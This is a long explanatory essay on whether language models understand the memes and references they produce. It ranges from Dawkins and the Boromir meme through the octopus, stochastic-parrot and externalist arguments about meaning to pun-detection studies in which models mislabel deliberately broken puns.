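# Do language models understand the memes and cultural references they produce?

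## Memes, understanding and awareness: what the question asks

Language models learn to predict text, and developers usually train them further to act as assistants. They explain jokes, write captions for meme images and quote films in conversation, and some comment on their own habits as they do so. People disagree about whether any of this amounts to understanding. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because the two sides often have different abilities in mind, such as finishing a famous catchphrase and noticing that someone else has misused it, which is much harder.

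A cultural reference is an expression that makes its point only if the audience recognises something outside the text, such as a film, a public event or another joke. A meme is a unit of culture that spreads as people copy and vary it. The two overlap heavily online, where many memes are jokes, image formats or catchphrases that refer to something.

### From the gene analogy to the internet joke

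In *The Selfish Gene*, the zoologist Richard Dawkins (1976) coined "meme" as a name for "a unit of cultural transmission, or a unit of imitation". He shortened it from "mimeme", which has a Greek root, so that it would sound like "gene". His examples were tunes, catchphrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots. He argued that successful memes, like successful genes, last, multiply and are copied accurately. He admitted he was uneasy about the last quality, because people nearly always change an idea when they pass it on, as he had done with the ideas of the biologist Robert Trivers.

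Because people picture Darwin's theory differently, Dawkins proposed that its meme is only what all the brains that understand the theory have in common. That definition requires understanding for ideas, but a tune can be a meme without being understood. His example is the saddleback, a New Zealand bird whose young males learn songs from their neighbours. Occasionally a bird makes a mistake that creates a new song, which younger birds then copy accurately. This can happen whether or not the birds understand anything about the song. Copying with variation is enough to keep a meme going, so a language model's ability to pass memes on, even in altered form, doesn't settle whether it understands them.

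Internet users later took up the word for more concrete and often short-lived things, such as a particular video and its many imitations. The communication scholar Limor Shifman (2013), in *Memes in a Digital World*, tried to make this usage respectable. Critics had complained that nobody could say exactly what a meme was, that the comparison with genes flattened human behaviour, and that the concept added nothing to anthropology or linguistics. Shifman kept the word but dropped most of the biology. She treated people as agents who choose what to pass on, and she named three things they can imitate: content (the ideas), form (the layout, sound or genre) and stance (the speaker's attitude towards the text and the audience). Someone who mocks a sincere video by reproducing its words and staging exactly changes only the stance.

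Shifman's definition also includes awareness: an internet meme is a group of items with common characteristics that people "created with awareness of each other". The linguists Geeraerts and Zenner, in *One does not simply borrow a meme*, similarly call internet memes prime examples of what Dawkins meant, "albeit quite self-conscious" ones. Human meme-makers know that they are adding to a series. A language model's output also depends on earlier items in the series, because the model trained on them, but this dependence is much weaker than awareness.

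Most image memes use a template, the part that stays the same from copy to copy. The computational study *Social Meme-ing* (2024) calls the added text the "fill". In its example, the template is a pair of pictures of the rapper Drake, used to show a preference for one thing over another, and the fills are the names of two machine-learning libraries. The researchers sorted 3.8 million meme images from the discussion site Reddit into 6,384 templates and grouped those into 784 clusters by what people use them to say. In 94 clusters, particular communities clearly preferred particular templates. Players of the game Dungeons & Dragons, for instance, had a version of the Drake meme with Matthew Mercer, a voice actor who stars in a web series about the game. Someone who doesn't know who Mercer is can still work out that the meme is used to show a preference, but will miss that choosing him signals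 membership in the community.

### A worked example: "One does not simply"

One of the longest-lived meme templates comes from Peter Jackson's 2001 film *The Lord of the Rings: The Fellowship of the Ring*. It is a still of Boromir, a weary soldier, forming a circle with his thumb and fingers. The only text is "One does not simply" across the top and whatever the maker of that copy has typed across the bottom.

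In the film, a council has just concluded that someone must carry an evil ring deep into the enemy land of Mordor and throw it into a volcano. Boromir answers that one does not simply walk into Mordor, and describes its guarded gates, ash and poisonous air. The dialogue appears in *One Does Not Simply Walk Into Mordor*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme. The entry traces an early image version to 16 January 2004, when a user of the Something Awful forum posted "One does not simply drive into Mordor". Later versions used "cowbell" and "telnet", an old command for connecting to a remote computer, but kept Mordor as the destination. The essay *Image Macros as Public Discourse* describes a later shift to plain exaggeration. In this looser form, almost any task can follow "one does not simply", and Mordor can disappear.

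In *Uncovering the linguistic rules at play in internet memes*, the linguists Vandelanotte and Dancygier (2025) describe the rule that emerged. The top line stays fixed, and the bottom line names an almost impossible action. The picture is a structural part of the meme rather than an illustration of the caption, so readers don't mind that Boromir has nothing to do with the task. According to *Image Macro Memes*, a chapter in their book on memes (Dancygier and Vandelanotte, 2025), each copy adds a case to the category of "futile undertakings that are impossible to achieve". Their earlier paper, *Internet memes as multimodal constructions*, describes the general mechanism, in which a few formal cues quickly call up a detailed frame, meaning background knowledge about a kind of situation.

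Suppose someone posts a new copy that reads "One does not simply / eat one crisp". The sentence is literally false, since anyone can eat one crisp. To get the joke, the viewer has to know that people who intend to eat one tend to finish the bag, and recognise that a warning about a deadly march is being applied to a snack. *Large Vision-Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Data Annotation of Memes* (Deng, Belongie and Christensen, 2025) lists what a reader of memes needs to understand, all of which the crisp joke uses: figurative language, cultural references and the interplay of image and text.

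People can use the meme without knowing the film well. The critic Austin Gilkeson (2021), in *The Fellowship of the Ring and the Memes of Middle-earth*, points out that the line does not occur in Tolkien's book, and he would bet that many people think it does. The usual still comes from slightly later in the speech, when Boromir makes the gesture it shows. If Gilkeson is right, plenty of people use the format well while holding false beliefs about where it came from. They would lose marks on a quiz about the origins of memes, but the quiz would not measure their ability to use the meme.

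New uses can also change much more than the bottom line. Gilkeson found a copy on Facebook that keeps the usual picture and opening words but adds, below them, the logo of the US Centers for Disease Control and the announcement "Fully vaccinated people may now simply walk into Mordor". Under that, Boromir rubs his temple in frustration. The announcement turns the prohibition into a permission, so the joke works only for a reader who takes it as a reply to Boromir's warning in the film. Someone who had learned the format only as "put a hard task after these four words" could not get from that rule to this joke. Google Maps, by contrast, used the film's own wording. Its walking directions from "the Shire" to "Mordor" carried Boromir's sentence as a caution, according to Know Your Meme, and the joke comes entirely from putting that sentence among real travel warnings.

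### Four abilities that come apart

Producing a reference is the least demanding ability, since it requires only a recognisable expression, which even a parrot can produce. Explaining a reference means saying what it refers to and why the combination is funny or pointed. Using it aptly in a new setting means choosing a case that fits, adjusting the wording if necessary, and leaving the reference out when it would fall flat. Recognising one's own use means knowing that something one has just said, or is about to say, is a reference.

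People often have one of these abilities without the others. A teenager may use a catchphrase at the right moment without being able to say where it comes from. A folklorist may explain a joke format well but write bad examples of it. Someone who has never seen the Boromir meme could write "one does not simply resign from the board" in a letter and not know why the recipient smiled. So a test of one ability is weak evidence about the others. In particular, a good explanation of a famous meme shows little about whether the explainer can use it well, because the explanation may repeat what someone else has already written.

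Testing whether a language model recognises its own use of a reference needs special care. A model writes piece by piece, and its input for each new piece includes everything it has written so far. If asked afterwards whether it was alluding to Tolkien, it can reread its own words and classify them, as any other reader could. A correct "yes" therefore shows that the model can spot the allusion in the text, but not that anything in the model registered it as an allusion while producing it.

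### How a language model learns, and why contamination is a standing problem

Training starts with an enormous collection of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers, receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. For example, when the text "One does not simply" is followed by "walk", the penalty is about 0.69 if the model gave "walk" a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 if it gave 0.9. The program adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection. Developers usually continue with fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples such as good answers to questions, and with reinforcement learning,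 in which people or other programs score the model's outputs and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. A vision-language model also learns from images. None of this training requires anyone to give the model a definition of a joke.

A language model's training data probably contains a lot of writing about memes. The Know Your Meme entry on Boromir, for example, gives the source, the dialogue, the words that people swap and dated examples, all in plain prose. When training data includes test items or explanations of them, which is called contamination, recall can look like understanding. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination because developers publish little about their training data. Famous memes are convenient test items because people agree on what they mean, but that agreement exists partly because so many websites have explained them.

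Deng and colleagues found some evidence that background text matters while building a tool to label memes automatically. They report that when they simply asked GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to interpret a meme, it "recalled related information about the meme", which improved its labelling. "Recalled" is their reading of its answers; they did not trace the information to any training document. They also pasted Know Your Meme's descriptions of templates into the prompts. In their survey of human judges, the open model LLaVA-1.6 reached 89.8% of GPT-4o's performance with the descriptions and 82.3% without them. The survey covered only five memes, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the improvement is what one would expect if some apparent meme comprehension is knowledge that anybody could look up.

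A model can explain a famous meme perfectly from recall alone, so a correct explanation doesn't show whether the model understands anything more. Looking up a meme is still a legitimate way to learn it, and plenty of people learned what the Boromir meme means from a website. Brand-new memes reduce the risk that the model has already seen an explanation, but a model that fails on one may lack the relevant news rather than the ability to understand, much as an outsider fails on the Mercer picture.

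### Kinds of awareness

Researchers use several easily confused terms for what models know about themselves. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it or using it for real work, together with its use of that knowledge. Behavioural self-awareness is a model's ability to describe its own tendencies correctly without having trained on such descriptions. A model would show this if developers fine-tuned it on conversations that were full of Tolkien quotations but never remarked on the habit, and it then said that it quotes Tolkien a lot. Introspection is a stricter standard, because the internal state that the model reports must itself cause the report, rather than the model inferring the report from general knowledge or from its own earlier output.

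A model could have any of these without the others. If it correctly states that it is a language model, it may be repeating a sentence from its fine-tuning. It may also correctly predict its own preference for Tolkien without having access to its internal state during any particular sentence. To establish introspection, an experimenter would want to change that state directly and see whether the model's report changes with it.

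Memetic awareness here means recognising that an expression is a circulating reference, knowing what it does for its audience, and knowing that one is using it. The reference need not be a joke. The term has no established technical meaning. It is useful mainly because a model might have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it might reliably recognise and explain other people's memes but fail to recognise references in its own writing.

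### Does getting a joke require being amused?

Functional understanding is the ability to explain, apply and vary an expression correctly, and to reject incorrect uses of it, including in new cases. Saying that a model understands the Boromir meme in this sense means that it can do these things with the meme. It leaves open whether the model has conscious experience, that is, whether being the model feels like anything.

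The distinction holds for jokes too, even though amusement looks like the whole point of them. People often get a joke without being amused. They may have heard it before, be tired, or find it offensive because they understood it. A comedy editor on the fortieth draft of a sketch may feel nothing and still know which line to cut. People also often laugh without understanding, as when they laugh along at a dinner in a language they don't speak.

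A critic can reply that the weary editor was once amused, whereas someone who had never found anything funny would be applying rules about something they had never experienced. This seems right as far as it goes. But tests of functional understanding could detect the missing experience only if it affected what the system did, for instance by making it worse at judging which of two captions is funnier. If it had no such effect, good scores would not be evidence of amusement.

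### What the two main positions predict

On one view, models that handle memes well have acquired functional understanding, even if they did so in a strange way. On another, they only reproduce patterns, producing fitting expressions because similar text was common in training, without a grasp that carries over to altered or new cases. Some critics go further and argue that training on text alone cannot give a system meaning at all, a claim the octopus thought experiment is meant to support. The more modest claim, that models only reproduce patterns, can be tested by giving them altered or new memes.

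Altered memes separate the two views most clearly. Take "One does not simply / breathe", posted with no context. The line is odd because breathing is so simple. A model that understands the format should notice that the joke doesn't work as it stands, or suggest a context that would make it work, such as the height of hay fever season. A model that reproduces patterns should give the stock explanation, that the meme humorously exaggerates how hard it is to breathe, as confidently as it would for a good example. If the material is unfamiliar, such as a template invented last week and shown in three examples, a model that understands should work out the rule and reject captions that break it, while one that reproduces patterns should do worse the further the material is from its training data.

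Both predictions need some qualification. People also do worse on unfamiliar memes, so a drop in a model's performance counts against understanding only if it persists after someone has supplied the missing background. And a defender of pattern reproduction can answer each success by saying that the model has learned a more abstract pattern. But a pattern abstract enough to cover the vaccination joke, the Google Maps warning and next month's template, and to reject the bad copies of each, would do everything that functional understanding requires. The two sides would then disagree about little more than what to call it.

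## The octopus thought experiment: can a system trained on text mean anything?

*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, presents the best-known argument that text alone cannot give a system any meaning. In its thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate desert islands and write to each other through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how each islander will answer the other. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable, and begins answering one islander in the other's place.

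The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it gets away with congratulating her. Then a bear attacks her, and she writes to ask how to defend herself with a couple of sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot help. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) describe what is missing: the octopus's expertise in using the word "coconut" would not help it pick out a coconut.

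Without the plot, the argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning links linguistic forms, such as marks and sounds, to something outside language. For Bender and Koller this is a communicative intent, the thing a speaker wants to get across.
2. A language model trained on text gets forms and nothing else.
3. Forms alone do not reveal what they link to.
4. So a model trained on text does not learn meaning.

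Bender and Koller represent the link between expressions and intents as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that someone can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means working out the right intent from it. The octopus has seen many expressions but never the intents paired with them.

The story also contains a prediction, which is separate from its argument. In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, an essay on teaching the paper, Guerzhoy (2024) restates the prediction that harder questions would necessarily expose how shallow the octopus's understanding is. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, which counts against this as a prediction about language models. Part of the reason is that a model has trained on camping guides, news reports of bear attacks and much else, while the octopus has read only one pair's correspondence.

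A sceptic can give up the prediction and keep the argument by saying that good advice about bears is still only form. But then no performance could count as evidence against the sceptic. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that if understanding is by definition a link between forms and intents, a system that deals only in forms has failed before anyone tests it. The definition may still be right, but the thought experiment gives no independent reason to accept it. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) points out that an octopus that breaks into a conversation because it is lonely must already have some idea of communication and a wish to take part. The loneliness is only a plot device, but it gives the octopus intentions, which sceptics usually say a language model lacks.

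### The stochastic parrot

A year later Bender helped to coin a phrase that became much better known than the octopus. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system that stitches together forms from its training data according to how probably they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". (Stochastic means involving chance.)

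They also explained why the output reads as though somebody meant it. When people talk, they rely on shared background and guess at each other's beliefs and intentions. Readers do the same with any fluent text, even text that nobody wrote, and so they supply the coherence themselves. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, Arabic for "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew. Someone reading only the Hebrew could not tell that the software had lost his meaning.

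The paper offers evidence as well as theory. When researchers removed accidental clues from some comprehension tests, they found that models had been relying on them. This supports the parrot description for the models and tests of that time. Later ones could give a different result, but that would not affect the octopus argument, which doesn't depend on test scores.

Bender (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots*, wrote that she had been following the phrase "stochastic parrots" on social media for about five years, at first because a linguist rarely gets to track a coinage from the beginning. Researchers remain divided over her view. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of specialists in language processing in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

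### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill reject the assumption that meaning has to come from a link to objects. "Justice" has no object to link to, and "perpetual motion machine" could not have one. Even "postage stamp" is hard to explain this way, because a stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or consist of a barcode, and nobody who knows the word has considered every possibility. People know roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards became a form of payment, people immediately understood that they could buy stamps with them.

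On this account, a concept's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts. Text is full of evidence about these relations because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the relations from text to working out gravity from the moon's movements. They cite a study in which a model trained on text recovered much of the information about which colours are close to which, without having seen any. They accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including what one looks like, but they don't think that part is the whole meaning.

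Their reply answers an argument about objects better than it answers Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, which is about intents. They are more tentative about intents. They argue that a model's output comes from structured internal states, which gives it one kind of intention, and they think it "probable" that large models also do some implicit planning. In 2022, they had little direct evidence of such planning.

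*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) surveys further evidence that text contains information about the world. The evidence comes from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words or pictures. Embeddings learned only from text can closely match embeddings learned only from images after a simple linear transformation, which amounts to stretching and rotating one set. The paper treats this as a sign of "implicit grounding". The match is a serious problem for the claim that forms reveal nothing about what they stand for. A sceptic can still object that the researcher has both sets to match up, while the text model has only its own.

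Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a more general version of this point in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). Suppose a model uses "and" exactly as logic requires, so that "A and B" follows from A together with B, and A and B each follow from "A and B". An electrical circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are on has the same structure, so the structure doesn't determine whether it concerns true sentences or voltages. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that "and" therefore means conjunction only if the sentences it joins already mean something, and that in a language model they don't. This is a good objection to the view that structure alone is enough for meaning, but it has less force against Piantadosi and Hill's more modest claim that structure is a large part of meaning and that models have a good deal of that structure.

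### Inheriting a name

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) question a different premise, that a model's training data is only form. They imagine ants at a picnic whose trail happens to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", just as a text arrives from Luke, a logic student, with the same words. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false, because it was Gödel who proved it.

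Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it is false. This is puzzling because Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and his only substantive belief about him is true of Gödel. If beliefs determined what a name refers to, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen take their explanation from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Luke got the name from people who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano, and that chain determines whom he is talking about even though he could not trace it. This view is called externalism because what determines the reference lies outside the speaker's head.

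A language model also gets its words from people. Mandelkern and Linzen write that its inputs are "forms with particular histories of referential use". If Luke doesn't need to know the history, perhaps the model doesn't either, and it wouldn't matter whether a learner could reconstruct the history from the text. Whether the model's words refer would still depend on whether it belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant way, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others use them. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have this intention, and warn against setting a higher standard than young children meet.

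Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that the intention is indispensable and that models can't have it. Kripke himself required it, because someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Intention also settles ambiguity. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, what she had in mind determines whether she is talking about an animal or sports equipment. They argue that a model has nothing corresponding to this, partly because it encodes the letters of "bat" in the same way whichever is meant.

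That last claim is true only of the first step in a modern model. Later layers recompute the numbers for each word using the words around it, so "bat" gets different representations in a report of a cricket match and a description of a cave. This removes one reason for thinking that a model couldn't intend one sense of "bat" rather than the other, but it doesn't show that a model does.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, referring to something takes little knowledge of it. Luke's word refers to Peano although Luke knows almost nothing about him. In the same way, a model's "Boromir" could refer to the character in *The Lord of the Rings* even if the model got every joke about him wrong. Their argument is about whether a model's words have meaning, and a model could meet that standard and still understand very little.

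### Libraries and librarians

Some people accept that language models' output is meaningful but compare the models to libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written and have no thoughts of their own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare, even if the page fell into the copier by accident. The copy's meaning is derivative, in that it comes from an original whose author had beliefs and intentions.

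The obvious difficulty is that models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald begin with a program that picks single words at random from human writing. Each word may keep its meaning, but a string of them means nothing as a whole, even if it happens to be "Shakespeare was born in 1564". They then consider a program that takes a human sentence and swaps in another name. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program preserves the structure of the original. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that modern models preserve something broader, which they call intelligibility. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So a new sentence can have derivative meaning when its words come from human text and the model combines them in a way that depends on that text making sense.

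New names are harder for the library view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and give true facts without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet defending the third estate, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take this to be the French revolutionary Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him that before, so the model had no earlier use to copy. In a second task, a model would draw a new picture out of typed characters, name its parts, and then use the names to describe it. They assume models can do this, but did not test how reliably.

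A defender of the library view can look for a human whose intentions give the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training. But they suspect that models without this training could do the task too.
- The developers, much as the maker of a thermometer decides that its numbers stand for temperatures. But two teams might build identical models for different purposes, and it would be strange if only one team's model produced meaningful text.
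- The user who wrote the prompt. But a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- The reader. They find this the most promising, but it makes it hard to distinguish a meaningful sentence from the same marks made by wind in sand.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest a simpler explanation, that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a view associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should therefore treat the new names as some evidence that models have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald claim no more than this, and add that spiders probably have beliefs too.

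The example is weaker than it looks, because the clues fit Robespierre best but may not all fit him equally well. The most famous pamphlet on behalf of the third estate, for instance, was by the Abbé Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution by decades. A false clue about "Peano" does no harm, since the chain of use fixes the person. "Marion Starlight" has no such chain, so either the clues or something inside the model must fix the person. Asking the model afterwards wouldn't settle which, because it could guess from its own clues, as any reader could.

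Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a language model's output has even derivative meaning, the kind a photocopy has because it preserves what an author meant. A photograph of an ant trail, by contrast, has no more meaning than the trail. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If the statistics of its text were the same as those of English text, training would produce the same model. So the model depends on the statistics and not on the meaning. Readers supply the "ersatz" meaning they find in its output by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and they can still learn facts this way.

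It's doubtful that the statistics of text can be separated so easily from what the words stand for. People write that coconuts fall from trees because coconuts do. If "coconuts" meant bicycles, people would write different things about them, and the statistics would change. One can reinterpret every word at once so that all the true sentences stay true, but that raises the same question about what human words stand for.

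### What the octopus could do with a running joke

Suppose one islander once typed "lurch" for "lunch", and "time to lurch" became the pair's catchphrase for announcing every meal. The octopus has never had lunch, but it has seen the original typo, every later use and variation, and the times when the other islander did not find it funny, so it knows the history of the joke about as well as they do.

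The octopus argument is weaker for catchphrases than for coconuts, because much of what a catchphrase refers to is text. For instance, the film dialogue behind the Boromir meme is available in writing, along with many later versions. Mordor is fictional, so people have no firsthand experience of it that a model lacks. Training can therefore supply a lot of what someone needs to recognise the reference.

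Text doesn't supply everything a meme draws on. The crisp joke draws on the experience of finishing the bag, which a model can only have read about. A model trained purely on text also has only descriptions of Boromir's gesture. Vision-language models have the picture too, because their training includes more than text. But pictures do not supply intents, which is what Bender and Koller originally asked for.

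The training data includes some audience reactions, since forums preserve replies and votes along with the jokes. From these a model learns how past audiences reacted, which is less useful for predicting how the current reader will react.

Social stakes are harder to replace. A Dungeons & Dragons player who misuses the Matthew Mercer version of the Drake meme looks like an outsider. If a model produces the same picture, the stated preference comes across just as well, but no member of the community is behind it and nobody can be embarrassed. Bender, Gebru and colleagues make a similar point about accountability, which they consider important to what words mean. The loss is large for a joke whose whole purpose is to show membership, but it hardly matters for the crisp joke.

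### Alluding, or writing what readers take as an allusion

An allusion is an indirect reference, and the philosopher William Irwin asked what else it requires in *What Is an Allusion?* (2001). Another of his essays, *Irwin Against Intertext*, defines allusion as "an intended indirect reference that calls for associations that go beyond mere substitution". The last part excludes phrases that merely stand in for a name. Someone who calls a dull meeting "our own little Mordor" wants the listener to think of ash and hopelessness, not just to identify the place.

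Irwin's definition requires an allusion to be intended, so someone who writes "one does not simply resign from the board" without knowing the meme has not alluded to it, even if readers think of the meme. If a language model has no intentions, then by this definition it never alludes to anything, even when readers find allusions in its text.

Many literary theorists would not give intention such a role. In *The Intentional Fallacy*, Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946) argued that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a work. For example, a line about mermaids in T. S. Eliot's "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock" seems to allude to one by John Donne. They thought a critic should ask whether the connection makes sense in the poem, not write to Eliot to ask what he had in mind. Hypothetical intentionalism, a compromise described in the Internet Encyclopedia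 of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation*, holds that a work means roughly what a well-informed audience would best suppose its author intended. On either view, a model's text could contain real allusions even if the model did not know about them.

Irwin's definition is more useful here because the question is about the model, not only its text. It also fits the ordinary distinction between making a reference deliberately and making one by accident. Whether a model can satisfy it depends on how much an intention requires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have intentions, but they set a fairly low standard for people. A speaker need not think about communicating, as long as her thought explains what she says. By analogy, a model would come close to alluding if it had an internal representation of Boromir's speech and that representation caused it to choose "one does not simply" over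 a plainer phrase. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that the representation was about Boromir, but researchers can look for such causes and have begun to do so in experiments on rhyme and wordplay. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the researcher Ellie Pavlick similarly argued in 2023 that the question of grounding should be settled by studying models' internal representations, not by thought experiments alone.

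Behaviour gives weaker evidence, but it is easier to get. An unprompted "one does not simply restart the server" is more informative than a caption written for a user who asked for an allusion to Tolkien, since in that case the intention could be entirely the user's. One test is to request the same advice for a reader who has never seen the film, and see whether the model drops the phrase or explains it. A writer who meant the allusion would have a reason to do either, because this reader would miss it, but a system that produces the phrase only because it often comes before a difficult task would not. Even a good result could be disputed, since some researchers describe what chatbots say as role-play, and the intention might then belong only to the character.

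### Competence without comprehension

Dennett's idea of "competence without comprehension" also fits language models well, and it describes something between a parrot and a person who gets the joke. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argued that nature is full of such competence. Termites build elaborate mounds that control temperature and airflow, though no termite has a plan of the mound or knows why it works. Computers do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett thought Darwin and Alan Turing had both shown that, contrary to what people tend to assume, something can do a task well without understanding it, and that evolution or engineering can build understanding from parts that don't understand.

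Applied to memes, this means that a model could be very good at captions and understand them no better than a termite understands ventilation. Unlike the parrot description, this idea doesn't require belittling the skill. It also isn't strange for memes, because both Dennett and Dawkins thought memes could spread among people who didn't understand them.

But Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and consists of further competences, such as noticing a mistake, explaining a choice, or adapting when circumstances change. Termites have few of these, and cannot redesign their mound when someone moves it to a new climate. On that scale, a model that writes good captions but misses what is wrong with "One does not simply / breathe" is close to the termites, and it would comprehend more with each further competence it gained.

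## Puns and rhymes: what altered jokes and a model's internals show

Noticing a mistake was one of the further competences that Dennett counted as comprehension. It is easiest to test with a joke that can break in a known way, and puns are the best example. The pun in "I bought a boat because it was for sail" has four parts: the pun word "sail", the alternative word "sale", and a sense for each. "Sale" isn't in the sentence, but the reader thinks of it because it sounds the same as "sail". The rest of the sentence has to support both senses. Here, "boat" makes sailing relevant and "bought" makes a sale relevant. If someone changes "sail" to "canvas", the link to the boat remains, but the joke is lost because "canvas" doesn't sound like "sale".

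This is a heterographic pun, because its two words are spelled differently. A homographic pun uses one spelling with two senses. In "I was wondering why the ball was getting bigger; then it hit me", "it hit me" means both that the ball struck the speaker and that he realized the answer. Researchers can ask a model to identify the two words or senses in a pun, and its answer is much easier to mark than a free explanation of why something is funny.

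Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A good pun is its own reword*, gave eight models puns and other short texts, mostly proverbs and jokes without wordplay. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recognised 98.8% of the homographic puns but rejected only 63.0% of the non-puns. Weaker models' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected 22% of the non-puns when the wording favoured the answer "pun" and 73% when it favoured the opposite answer.

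Human annotators also checked whether the models' explanations named the right words. For heterographic puns, GPT-4 Turbo named the alternative word 90% of the time, Google's Gemini Pro 42%, and the small open model Llama 2 only 11%. Human-written explanations named it 97% of the time. Llama 2 named the pun word itself 69% of the time, but a model can copy that word from the sentence, while it has to come up with the alternative.

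### Breaking puns on purpose

*Pun Unintended* (Zangari, Marcuzzo and colleagues, 2025) went further by systematically damaging puns. It tested seven models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Mistral 3, DeepSeek-R1 (a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reasons at length before answering), and a smaller model trained to imitate R1. The models' developers have since replaced all seven.

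The first round used three collections. The first was a cleaned-up version of the standard 2017 set. For the second, other researchers had turned 632 puns into non-puns by changing one word in each. For the third, Zangari and colleagues collected or wrote 128 puns, partly to avoid contamination, and paired each with a rephrased version that had no pun. For instance, in the rephrased version of a pun where a buffalo says "Bison" to his son, the buffalo asks him a question instead, and the answer is "I do not know".

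They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (what share of the sentences a model calls puns are puns) and recall (what share of the puns it finds). GPT-4o's best scores were 93.0% on the standard set, 83.3% on the single-word changes and 86.9% on the new puns. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that answers "pun" every time gets an F1 of 66.7% on a set that is half puns, with 50% precision and 100% recall.

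Models can also score well on the standard set by using shortcuts. RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019, scored 92.5% on it after fine-tuning on a separate portion, about the same as GPT-4o. But it scored 64.0% on the new puns and 65.7% on the single-word changes, slightly worse than if it had labelled every sentence a pun. This is partly because the standard set contains many stock formats, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". Zangari and colleagues identified six of these, including "Doctor, Doctor" and "I used to ... but". In the portion they used for testing, 173 sentences contained one of the six, and 171 of those were puns.

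The PunnyPattern dataset contains 100 puns and 100 non-puns for each of six formats, so a model can't identify a pun by its format alone. For example, it includes "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" and a version that replaces "a joke" with "chaotic". Precision, the share of sentences labeled as puns that were puns, fell by about 15 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 found 98.3% of the puns, but its precision was only 69.5%. By a rough calculation, it labeled more than four in ten of the non-puns as puns.

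The second new set, PunBreak, starts from 200 puns and replaces the pun word in four ways. One original is "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", where "dragon" plays on "drag on".

| What replaces the pun word | Result |
|---|---|
| A near-synonym of the pun word | "... a tendency to wyvern" |
| A near-synonym of the alternative | "... a tendency to prolong" |
| Nonsense that sounds similar | "... a tendency to brag gone" |
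| A random word | "... a tendency to tick" |

None of the 800 altered sentences is a working pun. GPT-4o, the best model overall, correctly rejected 59% of the sentences that used a near-synonym of the alternative word, its best category, but only 33% of those that used similar-sounding nonsense. On a control group of ordinary random sentences, the models were right more than 80% of the time. The models' average accuracy was above 0.83 on the existing benchmarks and dropped by 15% on PunnyPattern and by 50% on PunBreak.

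"Old LLMs never die, they just lose their attention" is a homographic pun for people in the field, because "attention" is also the name of a mechanism inside large language models (LLMs). Zangari and colleagues replaced "attention" with "ukulele", which fits the sentence badly and has no second meaning that would make sense of it. GPT-4o still called the sentence a pun, claiming that "ukulele" sounds like "you-kill-LLM". Its answer includes the parts of a good explanation, with a pun word, an alternative and a supposed similarity of sound, but the two barely sound alike.

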